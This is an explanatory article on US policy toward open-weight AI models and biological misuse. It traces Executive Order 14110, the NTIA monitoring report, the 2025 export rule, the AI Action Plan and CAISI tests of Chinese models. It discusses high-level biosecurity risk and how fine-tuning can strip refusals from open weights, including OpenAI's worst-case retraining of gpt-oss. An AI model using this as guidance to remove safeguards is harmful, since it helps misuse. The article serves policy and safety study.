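# US government policy on open-weight AI models and biological misuse, from Executive Order 14110 to the AI Action Plan

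## What did Executive Order 14110 require for open-weight models and biological risks?

An AI model consists largely of weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine the model's output for a given input. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Many developers offer closed models, keeping the weights private and giving users access only through the developer's own service. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. US government texts from 2023 and 2024 use the longer phrase "widely available model weights".

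A developer who discovers a problem in a closed model can change the model, refuse a type of request or shut an account. The developer of an open-weight model loses that control on publication, because copies remain on users' machines even if the developer takes down the original download. Safeguards are weaker for the same reason. A closed model usually has refusals trained into it, plus filters and monitoring on the developer's servers that users cannot change. The developer of an open-weight model can also train refusals into it, but users can train the weights further and run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. Openness also has value because researchers can examine the model, and small firms and laboratories can adapt it without asking permission.

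Since 2023 the US government has had to decide whether the risk of biological misuse justifies limits on the release of open-weight AI models. It has addressed this question in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, a July 2024 report by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), and the AI Action Plan of July 2025.

One biological worry is that a chatbot could coach an untrained person through work that used to need an expert. The other is that an expert might design something new with a biological AI model, which learns mainly from data such as DNA or protein sequences. Hopkins, in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, says chatbots increase the number of people able to cause harm, while some biological models could also make the worst possible harm more severe. Hopkins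 adds that the distinction is becoming less clear because chatbots can now operate biological models directly.

### The definition and the duty to report

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023) on 30 October 2023. The order relies on a new category, the "dual-use foundation model". Section 3(k) defines this as a model that is trained on broad data, generally without human labeling, has at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) and can be used in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The section's first example is a model that substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The other two examples are models that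 enable powerful cyberattacks and models that enable the evasion of human control.

Under the closing sentence of section 3(k), which matters a good deal for open-weight models, a model met the definition even if it was provided to users with technical safeguards against the dangerous uses. The definition depended on the model's underlying capability, so a developer could not argue that its model fell outside the category because it refused biological questions.

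Section 4.2 attached a duty to the category. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for the sake of national defense. Within 90 days the Secretary of Commerce was to require companies developing potential dual-use foundation models, or intending to, to report on:

- their training activities, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated threats
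- who owned and held the weights, and the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or faulty behavior, and any steps taken in response.

Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued testing guidance, the third item had to include the results of any tests the company had run on whether its model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use.

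The definition is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet, so the order set interim thresholds based on computing power. It covered models trained using more than 10^26 operations, or single arithmetic steps. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The 3(k) example about non-experts best fits concerns about chatbots, while the lower threshold brought in specialized biological models. Hopkins says one reason to treat these models separately is that, although they are smaller than the leading general models, their training data may give them more worrying biological capabilities.

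The duty was only to report. The order did not prohibit companies from publishing weights or require them to get a license or government approval first, and section 4.2 set no standard that models had to meet in the tests. A company could report a worrying result, describe its mitigations and still publish the weights without breaching the order.

### Where the thresholds fell

Computing power is appealing as a reporting trigger mainly because it is easy to count before anyone has tested a model, but it is a crude proxy for danger. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called the general threshold arbitrary, and the biological threshold also had problems. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* surveyed nearly a hundred biological models in early 2024 and found only one above the biological threshold of 10^23 operations.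 That model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, exceeded the threshold about sixfold, but its developers were Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap, which made it an awkward first case for a US reporting requirement. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten below the threshold, and training compute in the field was growing eight- to tenfold a year. Most of the models surveyed were already free to download.

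Epoch AI also found that the word "primarily" left a gap in the reporting requirement. A general model trained with 10^25 operations could be trained on all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences without exceeding either threshold, because biological data would still be a minority of its training data. Galactica-120B, a language model for science, was an existing example. It was trained with more than 10^23 operations on data that included biological databases, but it probably did not have to be reported.

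Some biosecurity specialists wanted different criteria for oversight. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) argues that oversight should be limited to biological models trained with very large computing resources (it suggests 10^26 operations) or with less computing power but on especially sensitive data. These criteria would have excluded many models the order covered and included small ones it missed.

### A worked example: Evo 2

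Evo 2, an AI model that reads and generates DNA, shows how the order's numbers would have applied. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California, released it in February 2025 with the chipmaker NVIDIA and several universities. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) reports that the larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. The developers published the model's weights, code and training data.

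Hopkins puts Evo 2's training compute at 2.25 × 10^24 operations. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives nearly the same figure (6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^24). That is 22.5 times the biological threshold and about one forty-fourth of the general one, so Evo 2 would have been reportable as a biological model but not as a general one. Neither threshold applied, however, because the order had been revoked by the time the model was released.

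The duty to report models would probably have applied to Evo 2's developer, though the order's wording leaves some doubt. Section 4.2 places that duty on "companies", while the neighboring duty to report large computing clusters falls on "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities". A lawyer could infer from the contrast that a nonprofit institute was exempt. Commerce's proposed reporting rule, which the Federal Register (2024) printed that September, defined "company" as any organized group of persons and said the term may include academic institutions and research centers, but this definition never got past the proposal stage. NVIDIA, whose staff co-wrote the Evo 2 paper, is a company under any definition.

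If it had applied, the government would have learned of the training run, the security around it and the results of any tests, but the release could still have gone ahead. As a voluntary precaution, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have nuclei) out of the training data. Brixi and colleagues found that the model handled the genomes of such viruses poorly, and that its scores were unrelated to how well proteins from human viruses function. This is decent evidence that leaving out data limits what a model can do at release, but weaker evidence about what an open-weight model can do later, since others can train it further. *The time window before biological AI spreads* therefore argues that evaluations before release should account for the capabilities a model could plausibly gain from additional data.

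### The biological tasks and the open-weights consultation

Beyond the reporting duty, the order mostly commissioned work. Section 4.4, on CBRN threats "with a particular focus on biological weapons", set three main tasks. The Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to assess how people might misuse AI to develop such weapons, and to recommend ways of overseeing the training, deployment, publication or use of the models concerned. The word "publication" brought open release within scope. The Secretary of Defense had 120 days to contract with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine for a study of AI and biosecurity, including models trained on biological data and the government's own pathogen datasets. Section 4.4(b) commissioned a framework for screening orders for custom-made DNA.

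The order devoted section 4.6 to open-weight models but took no position on whether to restrict their release. It acknowledged that publishing weights can greatly benefit innovation but also carries "substantial security risks", including that users can remove a model's safeguards. It directed the Commerce Department to consult the public on those risks, on the benefits for research, including AI safety research, and on possible voluntary, regulatory and international mechanisms. The department had 270 days from the signing to send the president a report with recommendations, which became the NTIA report of July 2024.

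### What the work produced

The Department of Homeland Security delivered its assessment to the White House in April 2024 (Axios, *DHS*, 2024) and published it in June. The report warned that widespread access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" (Bloomberg Government, *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team*, 2024) by helping hostile actors plan and carry out CBRN attacks. It also found that the country had no overarching legal framework for overseeing AI research and development.

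The Department of Homeland Security's recommendations, summarized in FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, stopped well short of a ban on open models. The department wanted government support for "granular release practices" for source code and weights, which suggests options between full release and no release. It proposed a standard framework for testing models before release, with outside red teams, and for reporting hazards afterwards. It also proposed criteria for keeping some sensitive biological data out of public databases that could be used to train AI. Restricting this data is directly relevant to open-weight models because it happens before a model exists and does not depend on controlling copies later.

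The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) came out in March 2025, after the order's revocation. The committee examined biological AI tools, so its findings bear on the worry about experts more than on the one about chatbots. It compared three harmful uses:

- *Designing toxins and other simple molecules.* Existing tools could do this, though the likely harm was local and not on the scale of an epidemic.
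- *Making an existing pathogen more virulent.* Tools might model some relevant features, but thin data and the complexity of the biology limited them.
- *Designing a new virus from scratch.* No available tool could do it, and the committee knew of no dataset suitable for training one.

The committee added that a computer-generated design can cause harm only once someone physically produces it, and that AI did not necessarily make this step easier. These findings describe the tools of early 2025, and the committee expected them to become outdated. It recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which agencies watch for particular datasets and capabilities and agree in advance how to respond to each. For example, if data clearly linking viral sequences to virulence became available, agencies should test whether AI models could predict or design virulence. The strategy tracks data rather than computing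 power, which the order had used, on the reasoning that good data tends to come before a new capability.

The Commerce Department began collecting reports with a mandatory survey, sent to companies on 26 January 2024, and proposed a permanent rule in September. The rule would have required developers to notify the department each quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days. The answers would have been confidential and would have included biological red-team results. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. It left biological models trained with more than 10^23 operations to a separate survey, so the rule alone would not have covered Evo 2.

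In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, a submission from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2024) objected to the rule's reliance on computing thresholds. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed and not finalized (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024).

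Section 4.1 of the order directed NIST to write guidelines for testing and managing dual-use models. NIST's US AI Safety Institute published voluntary draft guidance on misuse risk in July 2024 and a second draft in January 2025. On 24 October 2024, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) instructed the institute to seek voluntary testing of at least two leading models before their release, including tests of whether they could speed up the development of biological weapons. It also ordered a roadmap for classified biological and chemical evaluations, and a Department of Energy pilot project to run them.

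The memorandum directed the National Science Foundation to bring universities and scientific publishers together to develop voluntary standards for publishing computational biological models and datasets that could be misused. This came closer to addressing open biological models than anything in the order's reporting scheme. The 180-day deadline fell in April 2025 and, like every deadline in the memorandum's biological section, came after the change of administration.

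### Revocation

President Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This ended the instruction to Commerce to require reports from AI developers, along with the reporting thresholds. Commerce kept its underlying power to demand information, which an earlier order had delegated under the Defense Production Act.

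The National Academies finished their study regardless. Executive Order 14292 of May 2025 revived the requirement that federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA from sellers that screen their orders, and NIST was still working with industry on screening standards in November 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). The AI Safety Institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), continued government testing of models through voluntary agreements with developers.

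## Why did the 2024 NTIA report recommend monitoring instead of restriction?

Section 4.6 of Executive Order 14110 left the question of open-weight models to a public consultation, which opened in February 2024 and drew 332 comments. The resulting report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), came out on 30 July. It advised against restricting the release of weights for the time being and recommended that the government monitor open-weight models and prepare to act if the risks grew.

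The agency compared three approaches:

- *Restrict weights.* The government could ban publication, control exports, require licenses or make developers widen access in stages. This might keep some models trained on biological data away from people seeking weapons, but it would also slow research, including safety research, and could push investment abroad.
- *Monitor and keep the capacity to respond.* This would cost the government money and burden companies with disclosures. In return, it would allow narrower measures later, based on better information.
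- *Accept or promote openness.* A hands-off policy would burden developers least, and subsidies or procurement rules could actively support open models. However, the government would understand emerging risks less well and have fewer ways to reduce them.

NTIA recommended monitoring because it found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It added that a ban would reduce the available evidence, since researchers and regulators learn about models partly by examining the ones developers release.

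### The marginal-risk test

The evidence in question concerned marginal risk, the risk that open weights add to what closed models and existing sources already pose. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- it was greater for open-weight models than for closed ones
- it was greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the order's definition
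- it came from future open-weight models, over and above those already released.

The last condition follows from the fact that a release cannot be undone. A ban on a new model achieves little if people already have copies of an equally capable one. NTIA reported that most commenters accepted this framework, but it also warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another.

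### The biological reasoning

NTIA identified two ways open weights could increase the danger from biological and other weapons. First, they widen access, because people who could neither build an advanced model nor get around a closed model's refusals can run an open one and train it further on specialist data. Second, they spread untraceably, because users can pass on altered copies, along with instructions, without the developer knowing.

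NTIA judged that no model of the time, open or closed, gave uplift (extra help with a harmful task) beyond information already on the internet. It thought this could change if developers trained models on confidential or carefully selected weapons-related data, or if models became much better at multi-step reasoning.

NTIA also pointed out, as the National Academies later did, that someone still has to physically produce a pathogen or toxin, which takes materials, laboratory equipment and skill. *Doomsday Isn't Coming, But Politicization Might Be*, a commentary that objected to NTIA's treatment of bias in AI, calls this part of the report "a more reasonable approach".

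The argument applies less well to biological AI models. NTIA noted that these models can create new information, whereas chatbots mostly repeat what already exists, and said that sufficiently capable biological models deserved attention whatever their size.

### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA's *Recommendations* set out a three-step monitoring plan. The government would first collect evidence through research, standard tests and, where the law allowed, compulsory audits. It would keep a list of specific risks, including unlikely ones. Each risk would have early-warning indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses.

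Officials would then compare the indicators with the thresholds. NTIA accepted computing power and parameter counts as a first filter but expected them to go out of date. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks, and Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, had about 7 billion parameters. Llama 3 8B and Evo both fell below the minimum of "tens of billions" of parameters in the order's definition.

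The last step was to act if marginal risks substantially outweighed marginal benefits. Action could mean restricting models, but NTIA thought other measures, such as limits on physical materials or on access to sensitive datasets, would often reduce risk more.

The monitoring plan depends on what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining a capability and open-weight models matching it. Suppose a closed model becomes able to guide a novice through a dangerous procedure in January, and open models usually follow nine months later. The government then has until about October to detect the capability, decide what to do and put a rule into force. After that, a restriction cannot take the capability out of circulation. NTIA therefore wanted audits to focus on closed models more capable than the best open ones.

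NTIA admitted that the government did "not currently have the capacity to monitor and effectively respond" to many of these risks. It called for more expert staff and looked to the US AI Safety Institute to test leading models. The advice not to restrict weights therefore relied on a monitoring system that had yet to be built. NTIA cited one existing piece as progress, the reporting duty in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, but that duty ended when the order was revoked less than six months after the report.

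### The decision matrix

An appendix, NTIA's *Monitoring Template*, illustrates how an agency could turn indicators into decisions. Its example concerns AI increasing the number of people who can make a weapon. The two indicators are how much specialized education someone needs to make the weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials are to obtain. NTIA stressed that it was illustrating a process, not proposing the example's specific thresholds or responses.

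In the table below, "models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of model. "Materials" means restricting access to specific materials. "Fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who use the developer's service to train a closed model further on, for example, biological data.

| Where the materials come from | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
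|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
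| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

NTIA gives the example of a person with a specialized master's degree who could make a weapon from materials that a specialty supplier sells without legal restriction. In that case, the agency should consider restricting either models or materials. If the supplier is heavily regulated, with licensed sellers and buyers, NTIA's recommendation for the same person is "do nothing". If an average person could make the weapon despite heavy regulation, the only option is to restrict models.

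Regulating a supplier moves a case down the table, so each column shows what a new control on materials would achieve. In the master's column, the entry changes from "models or materials" under no restrictions to "do nothing" under heavy regulation, so controls on materials can fully replace controls on weights. In the average-person column, the entry under heavy regulation is "models", so controls on weights are still needed. NTIA does not explain the difference, but a plausible reason is that no licensing system is perfect, and even a small amount of material that gets through matters much more when almost anyone could use it.

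Controls on materials can therefore substitute for controls on weights when the supply of materials can still be restricted and the work still takes advanced training. For weapons within reach of an average person or a hobbyist, they can at most delay misuse. AI itself can bring a weapon within reach of people with less training. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, may reduce the expertise people need to use specialized biological tools.

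The matrix leaves out part of the problem. Its doctorate column never lists restricting models, and NTIA explicitly set aside the separate risk of sophisticated scientists creating more potent weapons, which is the main worry about biological AI models. The "models" option also covers closed models, so an entry in the table does not show that openness adds to the risk. Controls on fine-tuning through a developer's service do not affect a model that someone has already downloaded.

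### Objections from both sides

Supporters of restriction object that waiting for evidence makes little sense when a release is permanent. NTIA conceded that proof of a risk serious enough to justify limits might emerge only after developers had released the models. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biosecurity tasks, also notes that a release cannot be undone. It suggests that the proposal to leave the most dangerous capabilities out of widely available models, while giving accredited researchers access after identity checks, could also suit some AI agents. In its comment to NTIA, the think tank RAND had described a milder form of controlled access, in which developers let researchers, small businesses or the public use a model through an interface without releasing the weights.

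The case for monitoring is that closed models give advance warning of dangerous capabilities, so the government can act before an open model has them. This works only if officials test closed models promptly, agree on thresholds beforehand and have the legal power to act. NTIA mentioned export-control law and new legislation as possible sources of that power but did not examine the legal question in detail.

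Opponents of restriction argue that limits would slow research, leave the market to a few large companies and achieve little while foreign models remained available. Some commenters told NTIA that the First Amendment protects publishing weights, as some courts have found for open-source software. The argument about foreign models has become stronger since 2024. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced open-weight models, which researchers say is narrowing its capability gap with the United States.

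NTIA replied that narrowly targeted restrictions might have smaller downsides, and agreed that the effectiveness of any restriction would depend heavily on other countries adopting similar ones. It also expected rules based on a model's capabilities, rather than its expressive content, to face fewer legal challenges. The foreign-availability argument applies only to capabilities that foreign open-weight models already have. If an American open model would be the first to offer a capability, a US restriction could still delay the spread of that capability.

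### Does the factual premise still hold?

Later results for closed models cast doubt on the claim that no model gave uplift over the internet. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports results from the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. A year later, in April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in testing by the nonprofit SecureBio, higher than every expert who had taken the test.

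Developers have changed their assessments too. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and it treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High. Two months earlier, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter tier of safeguards, called ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model would give such help. Both decisions were partly precautionary, and neither shows that a novice has created a biological threat with a model's help.

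The evidence about experts is a little more direct. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of a closed OpenAI model in mid-2026 with the company's content filters switched off. SecureBio's scientists concluded that the model gave "meaningful expert uplift on dual-use tasks", though it still needed human judgment. The assessment relied on specialists working with the model and had no control group.

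A high test score is also weak evidence of ability to do physical work, the other half of NTIA's reasoning. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by RAND, argues that safety assessments overrate hands-on skill as a barrier. One of its cases is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined individual can learn difficult laboratory work, though making explosives is an imperfect guide to growing viruses. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) still treats physical execution as a barrier, though one that automated laboratories could lower. It lists the marginal risk of openly released models as an unresolved question.

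#### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI made the most detailed attempt to answer that question for a single open-weight release, its gpt-oss models, before publishing them in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled adversary with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the larger gpt-oss model but not build an equivalent from scratch. They trained a version of the model not to refuse requests and to be as capable as possible in biology. They compared it with o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

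On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained model scored one point above o3 on one and below it on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four SecureBio tests it performed about as well as o3 overall, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss.

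Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability. OpenAI was evaluating its own model, mostly with harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. But it did not retrain the competing open models, so the study probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

Under the marginal-risk test, every release can pass if each new model adds only a little to the one before, even as the total capability available to anyone keeps rising. NTIA recognized part of this problem when it warned about equally unsafe models, but its test set no limit on total capability.

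#### Newer measurements of open models

Results from 2026 show that open-weight models trail closed ones in biological ability and safeguards. *BioStudyBench* (October 2026) gave eight models 25 tasks based on recent biomedical studies and ran each task three times. With data and tools, the four open-weight models passed an average of 70%, and the four closed models passed 89%. Without them, the averages were 26% and 40%. The best open model, GLM 5.3, passed 81.3% with data, compared with 94.7% for GPT-6 Astra. These tasks measure ordinary biomedical analysis, not the ability to cause harm, and the averages depend on which models were tested.

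The difference in safeguards is larger. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes tests of 52 models on 542 prompts written by experts. The most cautious model refused almost all the dangerous prompts, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half.

Users can train refusals out of an open model, so some developers, including Evo 2's, also limit hazardous material in the training data. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on its biological performance. Wei et al. (2025) consider it unclear whether filtering the data of open-weight biological models remains effective against determined actors, and propose a method for testing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the real-world effectiveness of safeguards for open-weight models a key gap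 in the evidence.

#### How long is the runway?

Estimates of the general lag between open and closed models range from about four months to a year:

- Epoch AI put it at about four months since January 2026, using a generous definition of catching up, according to *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026).
- *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can more easily train for public tests, which makes the gap look smaller.
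- *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave a figure of about one year, based on data from 2025.

None of these figures comes specifically from biological tests. The gpt-oss study provides a rough biological comparison. Its retrained open model matched o3 on SecureBio's tests about four months after o3's April 2025 release, though not on most of OpenAI's tests.

If open-weight models lag in biological ability by as much as they do in general ability, they reached the level of ChatGPT Agent sometime between November 2025 and July 2026. The time to prepare for that level of capability would then already be over. Confirming this would require retraining the newest open-weight models in the way OpenAI did and then testing their biological ability, because their scores as released may understate what a determined user could get from them.

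## What has the government done about open-weight models since the 2025 AI Action Plan?

Since the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the federal government has encouraged American open-weight models and let developers decide whether to release them. It has also tested several Chinese open models and set up voluntary early access to some powerful new models. None of these measures makes the release of weights depend on biological risk.

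### The export rule of January 2025

The government came closest to restricting weights with an export rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a week before the Biden administration left office. The rule would have imposed the first US export controls on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

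The rule would have required a company to get a license before sending a closed model's weights to any other country if training had taken more than 10^26 operations, the general threshold in Executive Order 14110. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) says BIS would have reviewed each application with a presumption of denial. A companion provision covered some closed models trained abroad on chips made with US technology.

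The rule exempted published weights. As ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains, it also did not control any closed model trained with less computing power than the most advanced published model. If a company had a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and another developer published one trained with 3 × 10^26, the company could then export its model's weights without a license. This resembles the last condition of NTIA's marginal-risk test. The rule had no separate threshold for biological models, so it would not have covered Evo 2 even if the developers had kept the model closed.

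BIS gave exporters until 15 May 2025, 120 days after publication, to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime. According to Steptoe, the administration objected that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. These objections concerned the rule as a whole, which also limited exports of advanced chips. The withdrawal removed a control on closed weights before companies had to comply with it, and did not change how published weights were treated.

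### The AI Action Plan

The White House published the Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The text, which appears in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has a short section on open models that makes four arguments for them:

- Startups can adapt them without depending on the provider of a closed model.
- Businesses and governments can use them with sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside company.
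- Academic researchers often need a model's weights and training data to run rigorous experiments.
- Open models could become global standards in business and research, which gives them "geostrategic value" if they are American.

The plan then says that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer", while the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It recommends five actions:

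- develop a financial market for computing power, so that startups and academics can buy it without long contracts
- work with technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models and data through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal pilot program
- build a permanent operation to run NAIRR
- publish a new national strategy for AI research and development, led by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)
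- have NTIA bring interested parties together to promote the use of open models by small and medium-sized businesses.

None of the five actions sets a safety condition on release, such as testing a model for biological misuse, removing hazardous training data or widening access in stages. The last action also gave NTIA the task of finding users for open models, a year after the agency had proposed monitoring them.

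In *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, published on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert welcomed the section. He took the sentence about developers to mean that the government would mostly leave the leading companies alone. He had an interest in the outcome because he had helped write the official comment on the plan from Ai2, a research institute. But he also pointed out that the NAIRR measures spread modest resources across many researchers, which does not solve the problem of building a leading open model.

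Not everyone in the administration supported openness. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some members worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared.

#### The separate section on national security

Biological weapons come up elsewhere in the plan, in a section on evaluating the most powerful models. It says such models may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of CBRN or explosive weapons. It assigns the testing to CAISI, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. CAISI is to work with the developers and with agencies that have expertise in weapons and cyber risks. (The plan's biosecurity section deals mainly with orders for synthetic DNA.)

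The AI Action Plan argues that because American models lead, their risks are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. NTIA had also looked to the leading models for early warning, but it wanted thresholds and prepared responses as well. The Action Plan does not say what result would be too dangerous or what the government should do about it, and its section on these risks never mentions open weights.

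The plan also does not ask CAISI to publish these results. It requests published evaluations of Chinese models only for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and only "as appropriate". Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of what a model can do with pathogens could be hazardous. But it also means outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI has tested a given model's biological abilities or, if it has, whether the results were worrying.

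#### How much the government has carried out

The most visible results have come from evaluation. CAISI has published a series of assessments of Chinese models. NIST, its parent agency, also lists an agreement for CAISI to help evaluate AI that federal agencies buy.

The Action Plan's recommendations on open models have produced fewer results. OSTP's August 2026 national security technology strategy includes AI among 15 critical areas, but Stan found no mention of open weights in the strategy's 24 pages (*The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, 2026). The strategy says its lists are not comprehensive, and Stan noted that OSTP still had to produce an AI plan. By November 2026, two House committee chairmen had concluded that the country lacked an open-weight alternative to Chinese models at the price and performance customers wanted, an outcome the Action Plan was meant to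 prevent.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese open models

CAISI's published assessments compare Chinese models with American ones, mostly on general ability and cyber skills:

- *DeepSeek models and Kimi K2 Thinking, 2025.* CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November, after earlier tests of three DeepSeek models. The tests covered cyber tasks, software, science, mathematics and censorship. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release. It solved 40% of the tasks on one cyber test, compared with 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5, but came within about three points of GPT-5 on graduate-level science questions.
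- *DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026.* CAISI put it about eight months behind the leading US models overall, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported.
- *GLM-5.2, July 2026.* CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this model, released in June, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Overall it matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cyber skills it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.
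- *Kimi K3, July 2026.* CAISI tested only cyber skills, jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best US models averaged 28.5.

The timing of the last test was unusual because the first results came out before the planned release of the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI launched the model on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on 23 July, but the US government had no evident way to delay the release.

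#### Biology in the results

The GLM-5.2 assessment did cover biology, but only as a test of safeguards. CAISI asked the model a private set of sensitive biological questions and measured how often it answered and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the US models tested, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not score whether the answers were correct, so a long, confident and wrong answer would have counted as compliant. The result therefore does not measure how much the model could help someone misuse biology.

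Part of the difference between the US models and GLM-5.2 comes from external filters. CAISI tested the US models with their developers' filters switched on, as ordinary users would encounter them, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the downloaded weights, with only the refusals trained into the model. CAISI also tested those refusals only with prompts, not by altering the weights, and called the results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

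CAISI's capability tests for GLM-5.2 included general science questions, some in biology. On one set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, the model scored 91.4%, close to the 92.9% scored by Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which is much stronger at cyber tasks. This score shows a good command of academic science, but none of the capability tests listed in the assessment measured how much the model could help a novice in the laboratory or an expert designing something dangerous.

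The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by SaferAI, a nonprofit that published results of a kind CAISI did not. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. The model refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused at least some biological questions, but both findings could be true. In CAISI's cyber tests, the model refused most openly malicious questions but never refused practical tasks without an obviously malicious purpose, and the same may be true in biology.

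### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

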